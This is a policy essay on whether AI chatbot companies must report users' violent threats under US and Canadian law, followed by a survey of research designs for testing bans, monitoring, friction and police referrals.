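No general federal law in the United States requires an AI company to report a threat of violence. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on electronic records, lets the companies it covers disclose messages to the government if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Lawyers disagree about how far the act covers chatbots. California and New York have passed laws requiring companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to crisis services, but neither law requires a call to the police. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge want the court to extend the therapists' duty to the company, and a ruling in their favor could create a legal duty that Congress hasn't enacted.

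Canada's federal privacy law for businesses likewise permits disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians promised to make companies report threats. The government's Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would not require this. Regulated chatbot companies would have to publish any criteria they use for notifying the police, though they could comply by stating that they have none. They would also have to publish the number of notifications and the circumstances.

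Under Canada's Bill C-34, if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, harm himself or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct him to a crisis service. The service must be available at that moment and let him talk to a human being. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that an automated reply alone would not be enough.

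The disclosure rule could become stricter in practice. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A company that ignored the guidelines would have trouble defending itself after an attack. A later review of the law would also consider whether to make reporting compulsory. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, puts this review at five years, while DLA Piper says the first review of the whole act is due within three years of its taking effect, and every five years after that.

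None of this is law yet. In early December, the parliamentary committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and was due to start considering amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

### Civil-liberties objections

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects even to the milder rules in Bill C-34. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that a company can't find every conversation it must interrupt without scanning a vast number of lawful ones. He says vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would lead companies to pass doubtful cases to the police to be safe, and that people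 would then avoid discussing terrorism, crime or their own mental health.

He is right about the scanning, and Geist (2026) objected to an earlier proposal on similar grounds. But OpenAI and Anthropic already scan conversations, so the bill would change less for their users than for users of services that don't scan them.

Neilson's prediction about excessive reporting is less certain. The bill penalizes companies for breaching its duties, but not for failing to call the police. It also requires them to publish how many notifications they make, which could embarrass companies that report too many people as well as those that report too few. Pressure from lawsuits is a more likely cause of excessive reporting, and it exists with or without the bill.

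He also worries that police will receive private conversations for which they would normally need a judge's permission. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights involved. Defenders of referral can reply that anyone who learns of a planned murder may tell the police, and that emergencies leave no time for a warrant. This is convincing when a company chooses to report an urgent threat, but less so if a government orders companies to search every conversation, because they are then searching for the government. American courts might throw out evidence obtained that way.

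Some supporters of tighter chatbot regulation oppose centering it on police reports. Owen and Hayes, writing for McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, argue that mandatory reporting is a last resort that applies only when harm is already imminent. They prefer rules on how companies design and test chatbots, so that fewer conversations reach that point. That seems sensible for chatbots that encourage violent users, but better design won't reveal the plans of someone who has already decided to act.

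A company could meet some of these objections by sending the chatbot's replies along with the user's messages. In both the Zhou case and the Brazilian one, investigators reportedly received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can show whether the user was writing a story with the chatbot, or whether the idea that alarmed the reviewer came from the chatbot. Leaving them out protects OpenAI from embarrassment more than it protects the user's privacy, and it makes an innocent explanation harder to prove.

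## How to test whether a measure lowers harm

OpenAI says its referrals to police are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't published a comparison with similar people whom it didn't refer. Without one, nobody can tell how many of those plots would have failed or been abandoned without a referral. The same problem applies to bans, monitoring and friction. A fair test needs two groups of similar people who get different treatment, and a way to find out what both groups do afterward.

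### Why simple comparisons mislead

If OpenAI compared banned users with other users a year after the bans, the banned users would probably have more arrests for violence, because reviewers picked them for seeming dangerous. Bans would then look harmful even if they had prevented some attacks.

In *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) studied Wikipedia editors whom moderators had blocked temporarily. The length of a block made no apparent difference to whether an editor broke the rules again, but editors whose blocks were later shortened reoffended far less. The researchers suggest that leniency may have made the system seem fairer. But moderators may also have been lenient mainly with editors who apologized, and those editors reoffended less anyway. Rule-breaking also became more likely after a block, although Srinivasan and colleagues (2019),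 in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, point out that nobody has claimed the blocks caused this.

Banned people also disappear from the company's records. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people and warns 1,000 similar people, and 200 in each group make another violent request to some chatbot within a month. The warned users use their old accounts, so the company sees all 200. It recognizes only 30 of the banned ones, because the rest used a new name or another service. The ban appears to have cut repeat requests by 85 percent compared with a warning, even though it made no difference. The people the company misses may also be the most worrying, like the unusually toxic members who left Reddit after its Great Ban.

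Cima and colleagues could study that ban by downloading 16 million public comments. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI can't see most of what police, hospitals and rival companies know about its former users.

### How many people a study needs

Serious violence is so rare that even a very effective measure is hard to detect. Suppose 1 in 10,000 flagged users would carry out an attack within a year, and a measure halves this to 1 in 20,000. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power) and accept a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there. For rare outcomes, the number of people needed in each group is then roughly

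*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error risk. With these rates, *n* is about 470,000, so the study needs some 940,000 people. It would expect about 47 attacks in one group and 24 in the other.

Testing whether a measure reduces a rare outcome can require more than about 800,000 people. OpenAI would need more than 1,000 years to find that many at its recent rate of about 800 police referrals a year. More common outcomes require far fewer people. Detecting a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 takes about 4,700 people per group, and detecting a fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 takes a little over 400 per group.

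### Outcomes that can stand in for violence

Most studies will therefore have to count something more common that plausibly leads to harm, known as an intermediate outcome.

| Intermediate outcome | Why it is worth counting | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A banned person opens a new account | It restores access to the same help | It misses people who hide well and includes harmless people |
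| A warned user makes another dangerous request | The person probably still wants the help | Users may learn to phrase requests innocently |
| A user shows signs of preparation, such as a weapon or a named target | Preparation is closer to violence than angry talk is | The signs are visible only while the person keeps confiding |
| A user gets a dangerous answer | It measures what the chatbot contributed | It leaves out help from other services |
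| A user stays in touch with a support service | Somebody else now knows about the problem | People who accept help may be the least dangerous |
| Someone reports a threat to police | It can capture harm from any service or none | Police may record more about people they already know |

The number of bans, refusals or ended chats is a much weaker choice, because it measures how active the company was. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) shows how misleading such a figure can be. It reports two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, with 100,000 users each. In the second, software hid offensive posts from half the users, who then saw 95 percent fewer of them. But these users didn't visit or post more often, or write fewer offensive posts themselves.

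Seeing less abuse may be a benefit in itself, but it did not improve behavior in the trials. Effects were also hard to detect because offensive posts were rare. In the first trial, users wrote only about two per 1,000 people. Judging by the smallest effect that Grüning and Katsaros could reliably detect, they might have missed even a halving of that number.

An intermediate outcome is easiest to defend if researchers choose it before the study starts and can measure it equally well in both groups. The new-account measure does not meet the second condition in a comparison of bans and warnings, because a warned user does not need a new account.

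### Random assignment

A lottery is the best way to get similar groups. Reviewers would set aside the clear cases, and a computer would randomly assign each borderline case to a ban, a pause or a warning. Any later difference between the groups would come from the measures or from chance.

In 1981 and 1982, police in Minneapolis tested three responses to people suspected of assaulting a partner or relative. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes how officers carried pads of forms arranged in random order. The top form specified whether to arrest the suspect, send him away for eight hours or give advice. In the six months after these 314 cases, police records showed repeat violence by 10 percent of the arrested suspects, 19 percent of those who got advice and 24 percent of those sent away. Victims also reported the least repeat violence after arrest,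 but they reported the most after advice. The researchers were able to interview only 62 percent of the victims.

Officers didn't always follow the lottery. Of the 136 people they arrested, the lottery had assigned 45 to receive advice or be sent away. Some of those 45 had probably refused to cooperate, so comparing people by the treatment they actually received would have put too many difficult suspects in the arrest group. Comparing them by the treatment the lottery assigned is safer. Reviewers at an AI company would also override a lottery when a message alarmed them, so researchers would have to analyze the results the same way.

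Many American states then made arrest compulsory. In later experiments in other cities, arrest reduced repeat violence by suspects with jobs, but among unemployed suspects it either didn't help or increased the violence. Twenty-three years after the Milwaukee experiment, victims whose partners had been arrested were 64 percent more likely to have died than victims whose partners got a warning. Illness caused most of these deaths, and nobody knows how the arrests might have contributed. In a reflection published by AAPSS, an American academy of social scientists, Sherman calls compulsory arrest the policy change he regrets most.

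A ban might deter people who have a lot to lose and provoke those who don't, and a trial that reports only the average effect over six months would hide this. Researchers should therefore plan, before the trial starts, to analyze a few such groups separately. They should also repeat the trial at another company and follow people for years.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Facebook's moderation software gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. It deleted comments above a higher threshold and warned their authors. Comments just above the deletion threshold are much like those just below it, so any difference in how their authors behave afterward should come from the deletion and warning. This kind of natural experiment is called regression discontinuity.

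In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used data on 412 million comments to compare users just above and just below moderation thresholds. First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of a further 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion reduced this by about 0.12, or roughly half. The reduction persisted for four weeks, by which time there was no clear difference in how often the two groups commented. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

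Repeat offenders also couldn't post for 24 hours, and the effect on them was about as large. This is relevant to AI companies that temporarily suspend users, but the study can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the deletion and warning.

The threshold didn't determine every deletion, because user reports and other systems also affected what Facebook deleted. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the difference in behavior by the difference in the share of comments deleted. An AI company could do the same calculation for accounts. Suppose it bans 70 percent of accounts just above a cut-off and 20 percent of those just below. Over the next year, police receive complaints about 9 in 1,000 people above the cut-off and 14 in 1,000 below it. The difference is 5 in 1,000, but the cut-off changed whether a person was banned for only half the people. For that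 half, the ban prevented complaints about an estimated 10 in 1,000 people (5 ÷ 0.5).

This method uses decisions the company was making anyway, so nobody gets different treatment for the sake of research. Its main weakness is that the result applies only near the cut-off. A person with an obvious plan to kill may react very differently from someone whose messages barely triggered a flag. At OpenAI, a flag leads to a human review, which may end in a police referral as well as a ban, so the comparison would mix the effects of the two. OpenAI also uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk in serious cases. If reviewers produce a score from these criteria, they might raise a worrying person's score to just above the cut-off, and the people on either side would no longer be alike.

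Chance delays offer another natural experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues used variation in how long moderators of a Reddit debating forum took to remove comments. OpenAI's reviewers have had a backlog too, but if they read the most alarming chats first, the less dangerous users will wait longer.

### Introducing a measure in stages

A company could introduce a new pause or referral rule in some countries a few months before others, then compare how outcomes change in the two groups of countries (a difference-in-differences comparison). Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly compared banned influencers with others whom platforms banned later.

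The order in which countries get the measure should be random. If OpenAI began with Canada because of public anger over Tumbler Ridge, violence there might fall only because the previous year had been unusually bad. The company would also need to measure the same outcomes in every country for several months before the rollout begins.

With few countries, luck can easily produce a convincing result. Six countries can be split into three early and three late ones in only 20 ways, so even the most favorable split would come up by chance one time in 20. Police regions within a country would provide more units, although users can appear to be elsewhere by using a VPN.

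### Following people to other services

To measure migration, researchers have to recognize the same person on two services. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, does this for some banned Reddit communities by pairing what members wrote before the ban with what the same usernames wrote on Voat.

AI companies would have to match phone numbers, email addresses or payment cards instead. They could convert these into codes using a shared secret key and send only the codes to a neutral research body, which would publish totals. If the conversion didn't use a secret key, someone with the codes could convert every possible phone number and see which ones matched.

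The research body would also need a comparison group, because many people use several chatbots. If 25 percent of banned users opened an account with another company within a month, and 10 percent of similar users who kept their accounts did the same, the ban would account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points. Matching accounts across companies would miss the same cases as the signals that companies share through Lantern.

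### Estimating returns that nobody noticed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company could use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many banned users have returned without being recognized.

Suppose software that compares devices and payment cards finds 200 banned users who have returned. Reviewers who see only the conversations find 150, including 60 who are also on the software's list. The reviewers have found 30 percent of the software's 200. If they found the same share of all returned users, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. The two lists contain 290 different people, so about 210 returned users are on neither list.

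Capture-recapture estimates usually assume that the lists are independent, that nobody joins or leaves the population during the count, and that everyone is equally likely to be found (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020, *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*). Counts of banned users probably violate all three assumptions. For example, a careless person who reuses a bank card may also paste in old conversations, so both methods find him, while both miss a more careful person. The overlap between the lists is then too large, which makes the estimate too low.

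Sun and colleagues recommend giving a range instead of a single number. In the example, 140 people are only on the software's list and 90 only on the reviewers'. The number unseen is

*OR* × 140 × 90 / 60 = *OR* × 210

where *OR*, the odds ratio, measures how closely the lists are related. It equals 1 if they are independent and 3 if being on one list triples the odds of being on the other. If researchers believe it lies between 1 and 3, they should report between 210 and 630 unseen users.

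*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) estimated the total number of attacks from the overlap between three lists: Dutch police reports, the records of a company that helps victims, and websites where criminals publish stolen data. The lists contained 57 attacks on large companies between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers estimated a total of 138. They also estimated 2,373 attacks on small companies but judged that figure unreliable, because only 12 of the 332 known attacks appeared on more than one list.

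A company with just one list could use a related method that Macdonald (2016) applied to markets for stolen financial data. The method uses the number of people who appear on the list once and the number who appear twice to estimate how many don't appear at all. However, catching a returning user may scare him off or teach him to hide better, which would distort the estimate.

### What happened after a referral

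Police could send the company a short, standard reply a month after each referral and another after a year. Each reply would record whether officers identified the person, found any real danger, arranged help, removed a weapon or made an arrest. The replies would help the company improve its threshold for referring users, but they wouldn't show whether a referral prevented harm.

To test whether referrals prevent harm, researchers need later police, hospital and death records for referred people and for similar people whom the company didn't refer. OpenAI may already have a suitable comparison group, because some people it banned but didn't refer under its old, stricter criteria would qualify for referral today. Reviewers could identify them from their old chats. If any still seemed dangerous, OpenAI could refer them at once. That would end the comparison for those people, but researchers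 could still use the records from before the referral.

Police records alone would give a distorted result. Officers who have received a tip about someone are more likely to notice and record his next offense, so referral could appear to cause crime. Hospital and death records depend less on police attention, and they can reveal harm to the referred person, such as suicide after a frightening police visit. But they are hard to link to an account if the company knows only an email address.

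### Which design suits which measure

The table pairs each measure with the most promising designs for testing it. The letters in the last column refer to the formula for the harm left after a ban: *r* is the share of people who return, *m* is the share who migrate, *a* is the harm that returning users still do, *k* is the harm that migrating users still do, and *v* is the share of harm that monitoring prevents.

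| Measure | Most promising designs | Main outcomes | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | A lottery between a ban and a pause in borderline cases, with matching across companies and capture-recapture | Returns, migration, threats reported to police | *r*, *m*, *a* and *k* |
| Monitoring | A lottery between close and ordinary monitoring of accounts that will stay open | Time from the first sign of preparation until someone steps in, dangerous answers in the meantime | *v* |
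| Friction | A lottery between different warnings or lengths of pause | Further dangerous requests, lasting contact with support services | How many people stop while they still have an account |
| Referral | Introduction by police region, with follow-up in police and health records | Violence, self-harm, harm caused by mistaken visits | How far outside help lowers *a*, *k* or the harm from people who keep their accounts |

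Friction is the easiest measure to test because users keep their accounts and researchers can still observe them, as the warning experiments on Twitter showed. Monitoring is harder to test because people who watch an account closely will notice more worrying signs, so those users will look more dangerous than others. A separate team should grade the chats from both groups without knowing which accounts were closely watched.

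### The ethics of randomizing dangerous users

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues write in their Facebook study that platforms have reason to avoid randomizing moderation, because users left alone may harm others and malicious people may exploit the experiment. Both objections are stronger when the possible harm is a shooting. The potential victims haven't agreed to take part, and asking a suspect for consent would alert him.

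Doctors generally accept assigning patients to treatments at random only if experts don't know which treatment is better. An AI company could follow the same rule when it tests measures for dangerous users. A reviewer would first decide which measures were acceptable for a particular user, and a computer would pick one of those at random. The trial would exclude anyone who posed an imminent threat. Reviewers could override the computer's choice if they recorded why, and an independent board could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

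The Minneapolis experiment had comparable safeguards. It excluded life-threatening assaults and cases in which the victim kept demanding an arrest. Sherman also had the unanimous consent of the city councils in Minneapolis and Milwaukee, according to AAPSS. AI companies have no elected body to ask, but they could seek approval from a regulator or an outside ethics committee and publish the results whatever the outcome.

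Companies can also randomize extra help. For example, everyone in a trial might get the usual ban, while a randomly chosen half also get a call from a counselor. If there are too few counselors to call everyone, a lottery is arguably the fairest way to decide who gets a call.

These precautions limit what a trial can show. If reviewers remove everyone who seems truly dangerous, the results will apply to borderline users and may not hold for someone with a settled plan. To study such people, companies will have to rely on cut-off comparisons, linked records and careful reviews of individual cases.

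A company that refuses to run trials and instead changes a rule for everyone at once still exposes people to an untested measure, and it has no comparison group to show whether the change made them safer.

### What companies should publish

OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is an opportunity to fill some of these gaps. The company has promised to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, give anonymized examples and include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular figures. To help outsiders judge whether its measures work, the report would need to contain:

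- Monthly numbers of flags, human reviews, ended chats, pauses, bans and referrals for violence, counted by person as well as by account. Figures for July to October 2026 would serve as a baseline for the violence safeguards that OpenAI announced on October 30.
- The number of banned people it caught returning, how long each took to come back, and how many each detection method found alone and in combination with others. Outsiders could then make their own capture-recapture estimates.
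- The share of users who made another dangerous request within one, three and six months of a warning or pause.
- The outcomes of referrals, including those that police judged harmless and those with no known outcome, and the delay between the first alarming message and the report to police.
- Error rates from a random sample of cases that a second reviewer judged without knowing the first decision. The sample should include dismissed flags as well as bans, since otherwise it would reveal only one kind of mistake.
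- The date and place of every change to the rules or detection thresholds.

The promised examples will be more informative if OpenAI draws them at random instead of picking cases that ended well.

Publishing all the data could identify the person involved in a single referral in a small country, and publishing exact thresholds would make them easier to exploit. OpenAI could instead combine small countries in the public tables and let vetted researchers use the detailed records on a secure system.

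Even a detailed report from OpenAI couldn't show how many of the people it banned moved to Claude or Gemini. Anthropic and Google would also have to count bans for violence the same way and help match banned users across the services.
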